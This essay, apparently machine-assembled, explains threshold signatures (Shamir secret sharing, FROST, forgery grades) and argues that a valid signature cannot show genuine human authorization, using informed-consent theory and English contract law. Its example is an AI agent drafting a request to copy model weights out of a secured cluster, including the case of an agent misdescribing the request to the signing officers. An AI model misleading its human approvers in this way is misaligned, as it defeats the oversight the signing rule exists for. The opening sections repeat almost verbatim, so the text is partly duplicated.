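# What threshold signatures can and cannot prove about genuine human authorization

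## What a valid threshold signature proves

A digital signature is a short string of numbers that a person computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone else can check it with the matching public key, which forms a key pair with the secret one. Only someone with the secret key can sign. The public key can only be used to check signatures, so its owner can publish it. If anyone alters even one bit of the signed message, the check fails. Browsers use digital signatures to recognize websites, phones use them to accept software updates, and cryptocurrency networks use them to accept payments.

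Anyone who steals a group's only secret key can sign as the group, so since the late 1980s cryptographers have designed threshold signatures, which require at least m of n separately held parts of the signing secret. Each part is a key share, and the person the group assigned it to is its holder. A holder who helps make a given signature is a signer, and a set of holders large enough to sign is a quorum. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, by Boneh and Komlo, describes a typical use, a bank where three of five executives must authorize a transfer. Bitcoin wallets with several owners use the same principle, as do many companies that hold digital assets for others.

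Organizations take a valid threshold signature as evidence that several people approved something. The signature can show that someone used enough key shares to sign a particular message, but not that the holders themselves acted, understood the action and were free of anyone's control.

For example, an AI company might keep the weights of its most capable model in a secured cluster of computers. (The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model.) An AI agent that manages the company's storage prepares a request to copy the weights to a machine outside the cluster. The company requires three of five named officers to sign the request, so m is 3, n is 5, and each officer holds one key share. The signed message is the exact string of bits that the agent assembled, which contains a model identifier, a destination address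 and a few parameters. A release program checks the signature against the group's public key and starts the transfer if the signature is valid.

### Splitting the secret

The usual way to divide a key is secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. A 2-of-3 example is small enough to do by hand. All its arithmetic is modulo 17, which keeps only the remainder after division by 17, so 22 becomes 5.

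Suppose a dealer wants to share the secret 7, using arithmetic modulo 17. The dealer picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line f(x) = 7 + 5x. The first holder receives the height of the line at x = 1, which is 12. The second receives the height at x = 2, which is 17 and reduces to 0, still a valid share. The third receives the height at x = 3, which is 22 and reduces to 5. The secret is the height at x = 0, which nobody receives.

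Two points determine a line, so any two holders can work out where it crosses zero. The formula multiplies each share by a weight that depends only on which holders are present. For the first and third holders the weights are 3/(3 − 1) = 3/2 and 1/(1 − 3) = −1/2. Dividing by 2 modulo 17 is the same as multiplying by 9, because 2 × 9 = 18 leaves a remainder of 1. The weights therefore come to 27, or 10, and −9, or 8. Then

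12 × 10 + 5 × 8 = 160 = 9 × 17 + 7,

and the remainder is 7, the secret.

A single share reveals nothing about the secret. The first holder knows that the line passes through 12 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 12; if it were 1, the slope would have to be 11; and so on, with exactly one slope for each of the 17 candidates. Since the dealer chose the slope at random, every candidate remains equally likely, however much computing power the holder has.

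For the five officers, the dealer would use a parabola instead of a line, because three points determine a parabola, and would give each officer a different point on it. Real systems also replace 17 with a much larger prime, typically about 250 bits long.

### From key shares to one signature

A good threshold scheme lets the officers sign without ever bringing their shares together. If they instead met, combined three shares to recover the secret and signed with it, whoever ran the computer they used would have the whole key from then on. FROST is one of the best documented threshold schemes. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) sets it out step by step as RFC 9591, a public specification from the Internet Research Task Force.

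FROST produces a Schnorr signature, a common type that relies on a one-way calculation. Everyone agrees on a number g in a suitable mathematical group. Raising g to a secret power s is easy, but recovering s from the result (the discrete logarithm problem) is, as far as anyone knows, infeasible on ordinary computers. The signing group's secret key is s, and its public key is Y = g^s. Each holder i has a share s_i of s. A program called the coordinator carries messages between the signers but holds no share.

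1. Each signer draws two random numbers, d_i and e_i, for this one signature. Cryptographers call such one-time numbers nonces. The signer keeps them secret and sends the coordinator two commitments, g^d_i and g^e_i.
2. The coordinator sends every signer the message M together with the full list of commitments.
3. Each signer feeds the public key, the message, the list of commitments and a signer's number into a hash function, which scrambles any input into a number of fixed size. The result is that signer's binding factor, b_i. Everyone can compute everyone's binding factor, and from these and the commitments everyone computes the same combined commitment R, which equals g raised to the sum of all the terms d_i + b_i·e_i.
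4. Each signer hashes R, Y and M together to get the challenge, c.
5. Each signer returns a partial response, z_i = d_i + b_i·e_i + c·w_i·s_i, where w_i is the weight from the secret-sharing formula.
6. The coordinator adds up the partial responses to get z. The signature is the pair (R, z).

To verify it, anyone recomputes c from R, Y and M and checks whether

g^z = R·Y^c.

The equation holds because the weighted shares add up to s, so the sum z equals the total of the nonces plus c times s, although no computer held s during signing. The random nonces hide each signer's share in the partial response. Signers must delete them after one use, since reusing them can let other participants recover the key. The second nonce and the binding factor tie each response to this message and this list of commitments, which blocks forgery attacks that worked against earlier threshold versions of Schnorr.

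The small example extends to a full signature. Let g be 8, whose powers modulo 103 repeat every 17 steps. The public key is 8^7 = 72. Suppose the first and third holders sign, their nonce terms (d_i + b_i·e_i) are 4 and 9, and the hash gives a challenge of 6. The first holder returns 4 + 6 × 10 × 12 = 724, which is 10 modulo 17. The third returns 9 + 6 × 8 × 5 = 249, which is 11 modulo 17. These add up to 21, which is 4 modulo 17. The combined commitment is 8^13 = 30, so the signature is (30, 4). A verifier computes 8^4 = 79 and 30 × 72^6 = 79, and accepts because the two values match.

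If the first and second holders had signed the same message, with nonce terms that also added up to 13, they would have produced the same pair (30, 4).

### Everything that enters the check

The verification procedure in RFC 9591 takes a message, a signature and a public key. With the signature's two parts counted separately and the public constants added, the full list of inputs is this:

- M, the signed message, a string of bits.
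- R, a group element that depends on random nonces.
- z, a number that combines those nonces with the key shares.
- Y, the group's public key, a fixed group element.
- The generator g and the hash function, which are the same for everyone who uses this version of the scheme.

None of these refers to a person. Y is a point in a group, and the belief that it belongs to five particular officers comes from a separate register or someone's memory. Each officer does have a public key that corresponds to their share, and the coordinator can use these keys to find out who sent a faulty response, but the final check does not use them.

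A valid signature also doesn't reveal the threshold. As Connolly and colleagues specify it, a FROST signature verifies exactly as if a single signer with the whole key had made it. The release program can't determine from Y and a valid signature whether the rule was three of five or two of nine, or whether one person has the entire secret on a laptop. For some users this is an advantage. Boneh and Komlo give the example of a web operator who splits a server's key among several machines and would rather not publish how many an attacker needs to break into.

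The inputs to verification don't record a time either. Some groups periodically replace their key shares while keeping the same public key. Boneh, Partap and Rotem note in *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures* that verification is then "oblivious to the epoch" in which the group signed, so a signature made last spring still passes today.

The officers can write the missing facts into the message, including names, a date and their reasons, but a valid signature doesn't prove that those facts are true. The hash function processes all of it as bits, so a false date verifies as readily as a true one. Boneh and colleagues point out that if signers must include the list of signers in what they sign, a dishonest quorum can frame other people by listing them instead. The signature scheme doesn't check the content of M either. RFC 9591 leaves that to the application and advises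 signers to inspect what they receive so that they don't sign arbitrary messages on demand.

### The unforgeability guarantee

The check supports a claim about key shares. Cryptographers define this claim through a game in which an attacker controls the coordinator and up to m − 1 of the holders, and knows those holders' shares. The attacker may also ask the honest holders to help sign messages of its choice, as often as it likes. It wins by producing a valid signature on a message for which it did not legitimately obtain one. A scheme is unforgeable if every attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible probability of winning.

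If the release program's signature check passes, that supports the conclusion that someone has used at least three of the five key shares on exactly these bits at some time since the key was created. The check can't show who that was, because the security game doesn't model who operates the devices.

Even this much holds only under assumptions, and an organization has to secure some of them itself.

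What a valid threshold signature proves depends first on honest key generation. If a dealer creates the shares, the dealer must choose good random numbers, keep them secret and erase everything after handing out the shares. A dealer who keeps a copy of the signing key s can sign alone forever, and every signature will be valid. Holders can avoid the dealer by generating the key jointly, but this can also be attacked. In a well-known attack on one popular protocol, a dishonest participant picks a contribution that cancels out the others' and can then sign for the group. Requiring each participant to prove that they know the secret behind their contribution prevents this.

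The attacker must also have fewer than m shares, and for an ordinary scheme that means over the whole life of the key. Boneh and colleagues describe an intruder who breaks into one holder's device a week. Against the five officers, such an intruder has a quorum after three weeks, even if each officer cleaned up the device the next morning. Replacing the shares at short intervals defeats this, since old shares don't combine with new ones. (An intruder who collects three within one interval still wins.)

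The remaining assumptions are mathematical. The discrete logarithm problem has to be hard, and a large quantum computer would break it, so FROST offers no protection against an attacker who has one. *Better than Advertised Security for Non-interactive Threshold Signatures* (Bellare, Crites and colleagues, 2022) proves security under a somewhat stronger assumption, that an attacker with access to a helper that solves some discrete logarithms on request still cannot solve more of them than the helper did. The proof also treats the hash function's outputs as perfectly random and assumes the attacker chooses at the outset which holders to corrupt, whereas real intruders choose as they go along. A generic argument extends the proof to such intruders, but it multiplies the bound on their chance of success by 2^n, where n is the number of holders. With five officers that is a factor of 32, which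 hardly matters when the original chance is extremely small.

For comparison with the human questions, these assumptions are in decent shape. I would worry about the dealer's laptop long before the discrete logarithm.

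## What a valid threshold signature proves

A digital signature is a short string of numbers that a person computes from a message and a secret key. Only someone with the secret key can sign, but anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The two keys make up a key pair. The owner can publish the public key because it is only useful for checking. If anyone later changes a single bit of the message, the check fails. Browsers use signatures to recognize websites, phones use them to accept software updates, and cryptocurrency networks use them to accept payments.

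Anyone who steals a group's only signing key can sign as the group. To reduce this risk, cryptographers have since the late 1980s designed threshold signatures, which a group can make only with at least m of n separately held parts of the signing secret. Each part is a key share, and the person to whom the group assigned it is its holder. A holder who takes part in making a signature is a signer, and a set of holders large enough to sign is a quorum. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, by Boneh and Komlo, describes a typical use, in which three of five bank executives must authorize a transfer. Bitcoin wallets with several owners and many companies that hold digital assets for other people use the same principle.

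A valid threshold signature can establish that someone used enough key shares to sign a particular message. Organizations take it as evidence that several people approved something, but it does not show whether the holders of those shares acted themselves, understood the action, and were free of anyone else's control.

In this example, an AI company keeps the weights of its most capable model, the learned numbers that make up the model, in a secured computer cluster. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. An AI agent that manages the company's storage prepares a request to copy the weights to a machine outside the cluster, and the company requires three of five named officers to sign the request. A release program uses the group's public key to check the signature and starts the transfer if the check passes. Here m is 3, n is 5, and each officer holds one key share.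 The signed message is the exact string of bits that the agent assembled, which contains a model identifier, a destination address and a few parameters.

### Splitting the secret

The usual way to divide a key is secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. A 2-of-3 version is small enough to do by hand. All arithmetic is modulo 17, so only the remainder after division by 17 counts, and 22 becomes 5.

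Suppose a dealer wants to share the secret 7, using arithmetic modulo 17. The dealer picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line f(x) = 7 + 5x. The first holder receives the height of the line at x = 1, which is 12. The second receives the height at x = 2, which is 17 and reduces to 0, a valid share. The third receives the height at x = 3, which is 22 and reduces to 5. The secret is the height at x = 0, which nobody receives.

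Two points determine a line, so any two holders can work out its height at zero. The formula multiplies each share by a weight that depends only on which holders are present. For the first and third holders the weights are 3/(3 − 1) = 3/2 and 1/(1 − 3) = −1/2. Dividing by 2 modulo 17 is the same as multiplying by 9, because 2 × 9 = 18 leaves a remainder of 1. The weights therefore come to 27, or 10, and −9, or 8. Then

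12 × 10 + 5 × 8 = 160 = 9 × 17 + 7,

and the remainder is 7, the secret.

A single share reveals nothing about the secret. The first holder knows only that the line passes through 12 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 12, and if it were 1, the slope would have to be 11. Each of the 17 possible secrets matches exactly one slope. Since the dealer chose the slope at random, all 17 secrets remain equally likely, however much computing power the holder has.

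For the five officers, the dealer would use a parabola instead of a line, because it takes three points to determine a parabola. Each officer would get a different point on it. Real systems also replace 17 with a much larger prime, typically about 250 bits long.

### From key shares to one signature

If the officers met and combined three shares to recover the secret and sign with it, whoever ran the computer they used would have the whole key from then on. A good threshold scheme never brings the shares together. One of the best documented is FROST. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) sets it out step by step and was published by the Internet Research Task Force as RFC 9591.

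FROST produces a Schnorr signature, a common type whose security depends on a one-way calculation. Everyone agrees on a number g in a suitable mathematical group. Raising g to a secret power s is easy, but recovering s from the result (the discrete logarithm problem) is, as far as anyone knows, infeasible on ordinary computers. The signing group's secret key is s, and its public key is Y = g^s. Each holder i has a share s_i of s. A program called the coordinator carries messages between the signers but holds no share.

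1. Each signer draws two random numbers, d_i and e_i, for this one signature. Cryptographers call such one-time numbers nonces. The signer keeps them secret and sends the coordinator two commitments, g^d_i and g^e_i.
2. The coordinator sends every signer the message M together with the full list of commitments.
3. For each signer on the list, a hash function (which scrambles any input into a number of fixed size) turns the public key, the message, the commitments and that signer's number into a binding factor, b_i. From these factors and the commitments everyone computes the same combined commitment R, which equals g raised to the sum of all the terms d_i + b_i·e_i.
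4. Each signer hashes R, Y and M together to get the challenge, c.
5. Each signer returns a partial response, z_i = d_i + b_i·e_i + c·w_i·s_i, where w_i is the weight from the secret-sharing formula.
6. The coordinator adds up the partial responses to get z. The signature is the pair (R, z).

To verify it, anyone recomputes c from R, Y and M and checks whether

g^z = R·Y^c.

The equation holds because the weighted shares add up to s, so z equals the sum of the nonce terms plus c times s, although no computer held s during signing. The random nonces hide each signer's share inside the partial response. Signers must delete them after one use, since repeated nonces can let other participants recover the key. The second nonce and the binding factor tie each response to this message and this list of commitments, which blocks forgery attacks that worked against earlier threshold versions of Schnorr.

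The small example extends to a full signature. Let g be 8, whose powers modulo 103 repeat after 17 steps. The public key is 8^7 = 72. In this example, the first and third holders sign with nonce terms 4 and 9, and the hash gives a challenge of 6. The first holder returns 4 + 6 × 10 × 12 = 724, which is 10 modulo 17. The third returns 9 + 6 × 8 × 5 = 249, which is 11 modulo 17. These add up to 21, which is 4 modulo 17. The combined commitment is 8^13 = 30, so the signature is (30, 4). A verifier computes 8^4 and 30 × 72^6 modulo 103 and accepts the signature because both equal 79.

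If the first and second holders had signed the same message with nonce terms that also added up to 13, they would have produced the same pair, (30, 4).

### Everything that enters the check

The verification procedure in RFC 9591 takes a message, a signature and a public key. With the signature's two parts counted separately and the public constants added, the full list of inputs is this:

- M, the signed message, a string of bits.
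- R, a group element that depends on random nonces.
- z, a number that combines those nonces with the key shares.
- Y, the group's public key, a fixed group element.
- The generator g and the hash function, which are the same for everyone who uses this version of the scheme.

Nothing used in the final check of a threshold signature refers to a person. The shared public key, Y, is an element of a mathematical group, and anyone who believes it belongs to five particular officers is relying on a separate register or on memory. Each officer also has a public key that corresponds to their share. The coordinator can use these keys to find out who sent a faulty response, but the final check doesn't use them.

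A valid signature also doesn't reveal the threshold. Connolly and colleagues specify FROST so that a signature verifies exactly as if a single signer with the whole key had made it. The release program can't tell from Y and a valid signature whether the rule was three of five or two of nine, or whether one person has the entire secret on a laptop. This is an advantage for some users. Boneh and Komlo give the example of a web operator who splits a server's key among several machines and would rather not publish how many an attacker needs to break into.

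The inputs to verification also don't record when a signature was made. Some groups periodically replace their key shares while keeping the same public key. Boneh, Partap and Rotem note in *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures* that verification is then "oblivious to the epoch" in which the signers worked. A signature made before the shares were replaced therefore still verifies afterward.

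The officers can write the missing facts into the message, including names, a date and their reasons, but the signature doesn't prove that those facts are true. The hash function processes everything as bits, so a false date verifies as readily as a true one. Boneh and colleagues make this point about names. If signers must include the list of signers in what they sign, a dishonest quorum can frame other people by listing them instead. RFC 9591 leaves checking the content of M to the application, and advises that signers should validate what they receive so that they don't sign arbitrary messages on demand.

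### The unforgeability guarantee

A successful check supports a claim about key shares, which cryptographers define through a game. An attacker controls the coordinator and up to m − 1 of the holders, and knows those holders' shares. The attacker may also ask the remaining, honest holders to help sign messages of the attacker's choice. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature on a message for which it did not legitimately obtain one. A scheme is unforgeable if every attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible probability of winning.

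For the release program, a passing check supports the conclusion that, at some time since the key was created, someone used at least three of the five key shares on exactly these bits. It doesn't show who used them, because the security game has no rule about who operates the device.

Even this much holds only under assumptions, and an organization has to secure some of them itself.

The key must be generated honestly. If a dealer creates the shares, the dealer must choose good random numbers, keep them confidential and erase everything after handing out the shares. A dealer who keeps a copy of s can sign alone indefinitely, and every signature will pass. Holders can instead generate the key jointly, but this can also be attacked. In *An Extended Hierarchy of Security Notions for Threshold Signature Schemes*, Cremers, Peltonen and Zhao (2024) reproduced a well-known attack on one popular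 protocol, in which dishonest participants choose a contribution that cancels out everyone else's and can then sign for the group. They confirmed that the attack fails if each participant must prove knowledge of the secret behind their contribution.

The attacker must also have fewer than m shares, and for an ordinary scheme that means over the whole life of the key. Boneh and colleagues describe an intruder who breaks into one holder's device a week. Against the five officers, such an intruder has a quorum after three weeks, even if each officer cleaned up the device the next morning. Replacing the shares at short intervals defeats this, since old shares don't combine with new ones. (An intruder who collects three within one interval still wins.)

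The remaining assumptions are mathematical. FROST depends on the discrete logarithm problem being hard, so it offers no protection against a large quantum computer, which could solve it. *Better than Advertised Security for Non-interactive Threshold Signatures* (Bellare, Crites and colleagues, 2022) bases its security proof on the somewhat stronger assumption that an attacker who can get some discrete logarithms solved on request still cannot solve more than that number. The proof also treats the hash function's outputs as perfectly random and assumes that the attacker chooses at the outset which holders to corrupt, whereas real intruders choose as they go. A generic argument would cover such intruders, but it multiplies the bound on their chance of success by 2^n, where n is the number of holders. With five officers that is a factor of 32, which hardly matters when the original chance is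 astronomically small. The guarantee is much more likely to fail because of a careless dealer or a series of compromised laptops.

### Grades of the guarantee

The words "did not legitimately obtain one" hide a choice. With an ordinary signature the matter is simple, since the owner of the key either signed this message or didn't. Now suppose that one officer out of five has responded to the request and the other four have never seen it. If a valid signature turns up, is it a forgery? Under the definition that most of the literature used before 2022 it is not, because one honest response was enough to make any signature on that message count as legitimate. Bellare and colleagues thought this too generous and set out five grades of increasing strictness. For a 3-of-5 group in which the attacker already has one officer's share, they come to this:

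| Grade | A valid signature counts as legitimate only if |
|---|---|
| TS-UF-0 | at least one honest officer responded on this message |
| TS-UF-1 | at least two honest officers responded on this message, perhaps to different requests |
| TS-UF-2 | at least two honest officers responded to one and the same request |
| TS-UF-3 | the TS-UF-2 condition holds, and every honest officer named in that request responded, except any whose commitments the attacker had replaced with false ones |
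| TS-UF-4 | the TS-UF-2 condition holds, and every honest officer named in that request responded, without exception |

Under TS-UF-0, a valid signature need not mean that three shares were used to sign the message. An attacker with one stolen share and one honest response has only two, but a scheme could let them complete the signature without violating the definition. A valid signature implies that m shares took part only under TS-UF-1 or a stronger definition. Where each holder is supposed to inspect the message before responding, a scheme must therefore meet at least TS-UF-1 for a valid signature to imply that enough holders had the opportunity to do so.

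For small groups, the danger is mostly theoretical. Bellare and colleagues proved that an attacker's chance of breaking TS-UF-1 is at most the best chance of breaking TS-UF-0 multiplied by the number of ways to choose m − 1 holders out of n. An attacker who can forge a signature with too few honest responses could instead guess in advance which holders would respond, and corrupt them. If the guess is right, no honest holder has responded, and the signature is a forgery even under TS-UF-0. In a 3-of-5 group, there are ten ways to choose two holders, so the factor is ten. For a 51-of-100 committee, the factor is about 10^29, so security under TS-UF-0 no longer gives much assurance of security under TS-UF-1.

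The original version of FROST reaches a stricter form of TS-UF-3 on this scale, which also stops an attacker from making a second, different signature on a message the group signed. A faster variant reaches only TS-UF-2, and RFC 9591 advises against that optimization because it removes the guarantee that the holders who began a signing session are the ones who finished it. Cremers and colleagues tabulated the published proofs for eleven schemes and found that all but one reach the equivalent of TS-UF-1 or better. The exception, a threshold version of the widely used ECDSA signature, is proven only at the lowest grade, but its proof holds even if the attacker can corrupt holders at any time.

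Cremers and colleagues found a flaw in the scale by building a scheme that satisfies TS-UF-4 but fails TS-UF-3, which should have been impossible. They fixed this by making the top grade stricter. They also used an automated prover to show that, below the top grade, an attacker with fewer than m shares can obtain a signature that seems to come from everyone named in the request, although only some of them responded. If the company's log lists four officers on the request to copy the weights, a valid signature doesn't show that all four took part. The Eurocrypt paper *uc4free existing threshold signatures are uc secure* (2026) generalized these definitions and proved that many existing schemes, including Schnorr types, remain secure as components of larger systems without changes to the protocols.

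### Separate signatures and combined ones

In a multisig, a program collects separate ordinary signatures and accepts the message when m of them verify under different keys from a list of n, which reveals the keys used. A combined signature such as FROST's is one pair of values that verifies under one public key, and it doesn't reveal which key shares were used or how many. The same questions about the people behind the keys apply to both.

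A multisig needs no dealer because each officer generates a key pair alone and uses the secret key as the key share. However, an officer whose key has leaked can't replace it without changing the public list. Multisigs appeal to banks because they provide accountability. After a fraudulent transfer, the signatures point to three particular executives. Boneh and Komlo constructed a scheme whose signatures reveal nothing to the public about the signers, but let a trusted party with a separate tracing key identify them. Tracing shows only whose key was used, so if a thief signs with the third officer's key, the trace leads to the third officer.

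## What genuine authorization requires

Suppose there is no thief, and the third officer herself signed the request to copy the weights. She may still not have authorized the transfer. She may have thought she was approving a routine backup, or her manager may have told her to sign and ask no questions. To explain what is missing in such cases, we need an account of authorization that doesn't mention keys. Medicine has a well-developed one, because doctors, courts and philosophers have argued for decades about what a signature on a consent form proves.

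### Authorization in medicine

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, say a person acts autonomously if she acts intentionally, understands what she is doing and is not under someone else's control. In the chapter *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, they define informed consent as an autonomous action that also authorizes a professional to do something. They require only "substantial" understanding and a "substantial" absence of control. Nobody understands an operation completely, but they deny that this makes true consent impossible.

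To authorize an action, a person must knowingly take responsibility for it and give someone else the authority to carry it out. An officer who signs freely but thinks her signature only confirms that she received the request has therefore not authorized it. A person can also comply without authorizing anything. Faden and Beauchamp compare some patients to a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal. The child complies but does not give permission, and a patient who simply does what the doctor orders may be in the same position.

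The account doesn't require a briefing, since a physician undergoing a familiar procedure can give well-informed consent without anyone telling her anything. It also doesn't matter who proposed the action. Faden and Beauchamp make this point against writers who equate consent with shared decision-making between doctor and patient, but it applies to the storage agent too. The officers can authorize a transfer that an AI system thought of and drafted, as long as they understand it and nobody controls their decision.

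Faden and Beauchamp define competence as the ability to perform a particular task, so someone may be competent to approve payments but not to assess a transfer of model weights. Institutions assess competence before seeking consent, to decide whom to ask. The company's equivalent step is choosing the five officers.

Faden and Beauchamp reserve the term "informed consent" for medicine and research because its history lies there. They accept that the concept could cover any substantially autonomous authorization, such as withdrawing money from a checking account. A patient decides alone, but the company's rule requires a quorum of several people. Genuine authorization is therefore approval given intentionally, with understanding and without controlling influence, by as many different people as the rule requires.

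### When courts undo a signature

Contract law, by contrast, treats a signature as binding unless someone can show a reason why it shouldn't be. In English law and systems derived from it, four such reasons are relevant to quorums.

A signature can be obtained through duress, which involves an illegitimate threat, or through undue influence, where one person exploits another's trust or dependence without needing a threat. The judge Lady Simler, quoted in *Banks Beware!* (Madge-Wyld and Allan, 2025), gives husband and wife as the obvious example of a relationship with a heightened risk of undue influence. *Supreme Court hands down judgment in Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank* (Wilberforce Chambers, 2025) explains that a court may set aside a signed mortgage if the circumstances put the bank "on inquiry", meaning they gave it reason to worry, and the bank can't show that it took steps to make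 sure the borrower knew the nature of the transaction and had legal advice. The bank's duty to take these steps concerns non-commercial relationships, so it wouldn't obviously cover an officer who signs because her boss did.

A misrepresentation is a false statement that leads someone to sign, and it can be innocent. In a judgment reproduced on Trans-Lex, an online collection of legal materials, a shop assistant told a customer that a form excluded liability for certain risks, such as damage to beads and sequins, when it actually excluded all liability. The trial judge considered this a misrepresentation, "though a perfectly innocent one". An AI agent that summarizes a request wrongly could similarly mislead an officer without any intent to deceive.

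The last reason is *non est factum*, Latin for "not my deed". Connell's *Not My Doctrine?* describes its origin as a defense for blind and illiterate people who, without being careless, relied on someone else's seriously flawed explanation of a document. Courts apply it narrowly. In *Saunders v Anglia Building Society* (1970), the House of Lords required the transaction to differ in substance or in kind from the one the signer intended, and the signer's plea failed. According to an Alberta Law Review comment, *Contracts-Mistake-Non Est Factum-Error as to Identity of Parties*, she was a 78-year-old woman who wanted to give her interest in her house to her nephew. The papers gave it to his friend, and she didn't notice because she had broken her glasses.

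That result shows how much the legal test differs from a test of genuine authorization. Suppose an officer means to approve copying the weights to the company's backup site, but the signed message contains a stranger's address. As in *Saunders*, she intended this kind of transaction, but with a different recipient. An English court might well hold her to a contract she had signed under such a mistake. Here, though, the mistake would let a stranger steal the company's weights.

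### Neighboring terms

Discussions of signatures use several other words that people easily take for authorization.

- Authentication establishes who or what sent a message. A bank that receives a payment instruction by email and calls the customer back on a known number is authenticating the customer.
- Approval is a decision in favor of something. A manager who clicks "approve" on forty expense claims without opening them has approved all forty.
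- Consent is permission from a person whose own rights are at stake, as when a patient agrees to surgery. The officers don't consent in this sense, because the weights belong to the company and they use authority that it has lent them.
- Accountability means that someone can later establish who has to answer for an action. If drugs go missing from a hospital cabinet that logs every nurse's badge, the managers know whom to question first.
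- Non-repudiation means that a signer can't credibly deny having signed. A supplier whose customer disputes an order can show a court the customer's signature.

A signature can meet some of these requirements without meeting the others. The group can hardly deny a valid FROST signature, but any one of the five officers can claim that other officers made it. A multisig makes it harder for an officer to claim this.

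Computer security also has its own meaning for "authorization". *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) distinguishes authentication, which answers "Who said this?", from authorization, which answers "Who is trusted to access this?" by applying an access rule. In this sense, the release program authorizes the transfer when the signature satisfies the three-of-five rule, whether or not any person approved it.

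Beauchamp (2017), in *The Idea of a "Standard View" of Informed Consent*, distinguishes deciding in favor of a plan from authorizing it. An officer may decide that a transfer is a good idea, and say so to a colleague, without giving anyone permission to start it.

### From signature to authorization

To conclude from a valid threshold signature that m people genuinely authorized an action, each on their own judgment, an organization needs seven premises:

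1. Someone used at least m of the n key shares on this signed message.
2. The holders used those shares themselves.
3. The holders are at least m different people.
4. Each of them saw the action that the signed message would cause.
5. Each of them understood it.
6. Each of them judged it independently.
7. Nobody coerced or manipulated any of them.

The check g^z = R·Y^c supports only the first premise, assuming honest key generation and the scheme's other assumptions hold. Evidence for the others has to come from devices, staff records, procedures and the people themselves.

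Intention isn't listed separately because it depends on how a person would describe what she is doing. If an officer presses "approve" on a request that is labeled "log backup" but actually copies the weights, she presses the button intentionally but doesn't intentionally approve the copying. She intentionally approves it only if she acts herself and knows what the action is.

Requiring independent judgment goes beyond Faden and Beauchamp's account of authorization, which considers one patient at a time. If two officers sign a transfer because they trust the third, each may well have authorized it by that account. But the company wanted three people to assess the risk, and only one did.

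The premises are also harder to satisfy together than any one of them seems alone. Suppose each of the six premises after the first has a 95% chance of holding when the earlier ones do. All six then hold with probability 0.95^6, or about 74%. A failure may affect only some signers. If an attacker deceives one of three signers, the other two may still have authorized the action, but two is below the threshold. If a fourth officer had also signed properly, the company would still have the three authorizations it needs.

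### Whom a key speaks for

A good register may not be enough to link a key to a person. Lampson and colleagues built a small logic for reasoning about this link, but the logic has limits.

The logic deals with "principals", which include people, machines, groups and keys. The expression "K says s" means, for a signing key, that the message s verifies under K. (K stands for the public key.) The expression "K speaks for A", which they write K ⇒ A, means that whenever K says something, one may believe that A says it too. For an officer with her own key pair, the reasoning runs as follows:

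K says "copy the weights"

K ⇒ Officer 3

Therefore Officer 3 says "copy the weights".

The signature check provides only the first line. The second usually comes from a certificate in which a certification authority, an office that vouches for keys, signs the statement that K speaks for Officer 3. In the logic, this is "K_ca says (K ⇒ Officer 3)", where K_ca is the authority's key. The certificate helps only someone who already accepts that K_ca belongs to the authority and that the authority may speak for Officer 3 about her keys. A second authority could vouch for the first, but the second authority's key would need the same support.

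More certificates can't remove the problem, because a person never makes a statement to a program directly. Lampson and colleagues point out that communication must pass over a channel, such as a keyboard, a wire or an encryption key. Any claim about who owns key K therefore arrives over another channel, which someone must already have linked to a person. Some links can be derived from others, but somebody has to assume the first one. At a company, the chain might begin with an employee in the security office who watched Officer 3 set up her device.

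Even when the link is correct, "A says" means only that one can proceed as though A had made the statement. Lampson and colleagues note that A "may not be present and may never have seen the statement". They also include a rule that lets any principal appoint another to speak for it. If Officer 3 hands her key to an AI assistant, the logic allows the conclusion "Officer 3 says copy the weights" while she is asleep. Lampson and colleagues adopt this rule for simplicity but would prefer to allow only some instances of it, because the general version is too powerful, for example when the principal is a group.

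With several keys, the logic also shows why premise 3, that the holders are different people, needs separate support. Lampson and colleagues write A ∧ B for two principals who make a statement jointly. If K1 speaks for A and K2 speaks for B, the two keys together speak for A ∧ B. But if both keys belong to A, together they speak for A ∧ A, which is simply A. The signatures are the same in both cases, so the conclusion depends on the register of who holds each key. If the register wrongly lists two people, it will follow that two people made the statement, even though only one did.

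A combined signature gives the verifier even less information. The verifier learns that the statement has a valid signature under the group key Y, and the company's register lists Y as a key that "speaks for" the officers as a group. "Speaks for" works in one direction only, so nobody can derive a statement by Officer 3 from the group's statement.

### Authorization by rule

A company might reply that authorization doesn't depend on what its officers really thought. It wrote the three-of-five rule, and under that rule a valid signature *is* authorization, much as a majority vote passes a motion even if half the members didn't read it.

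This objection is serious and has plenty of legal support. The best-known case is *L'Estrange v. F. Graucob, Limited* (1934), as reported by ICLR, the publisher of the official English law reports. Miss L'Estrange signed an order for an automatic slot machine that did not work, and she lost because a clause in small print excluded any implied warranty. The summary *L'Estrange v F Graucob Limited* quotes Lord Justice Scrutton, who held that when someone signs a contractual document without fraud or misrepresentation, "it is wholly immaterial whether he has read the document or not". Clarke and Kapnoullas count Lord Denning, who had won the case as the seller's barrister, among the rule's critics. The rule has survived, however, and McKendrick notes in *Contract Law* that the High Court of Australia strongly affirmed it in 2004.

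Legislators have done the same for digital signatures. *Electronic signatures*, a section of the EU's eIDAS regulation as adopted in 2014, gives a "qualified" electronic signature the same legal effect as a handwritten one. A qualified signature requires an approved signing device and a certificate from a supervised provider. Courts also may not reject other electronic signatures as evidence merely because they aren't qualified. The officers' FROST signature probably wouldn't be qualified, since a qualified certificate identifies an individual signatory.

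A version of the objection also arises in medicine. Faden and Beauchamp recognize a second sense of informed consent, "effective consent", which is whatever satisfies an institution's rules. They cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form was valid if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the actual patient did not. Miller and Wertheimer go further in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011), proposing to replace autonomous authorization as the test of valid consent with whether the parties dealt fairly with each other. This has some appeal for whoever relies on a signature, since an engineer who starts the transfer after a proper check has done nothing wrong, even if the officers were deceived.

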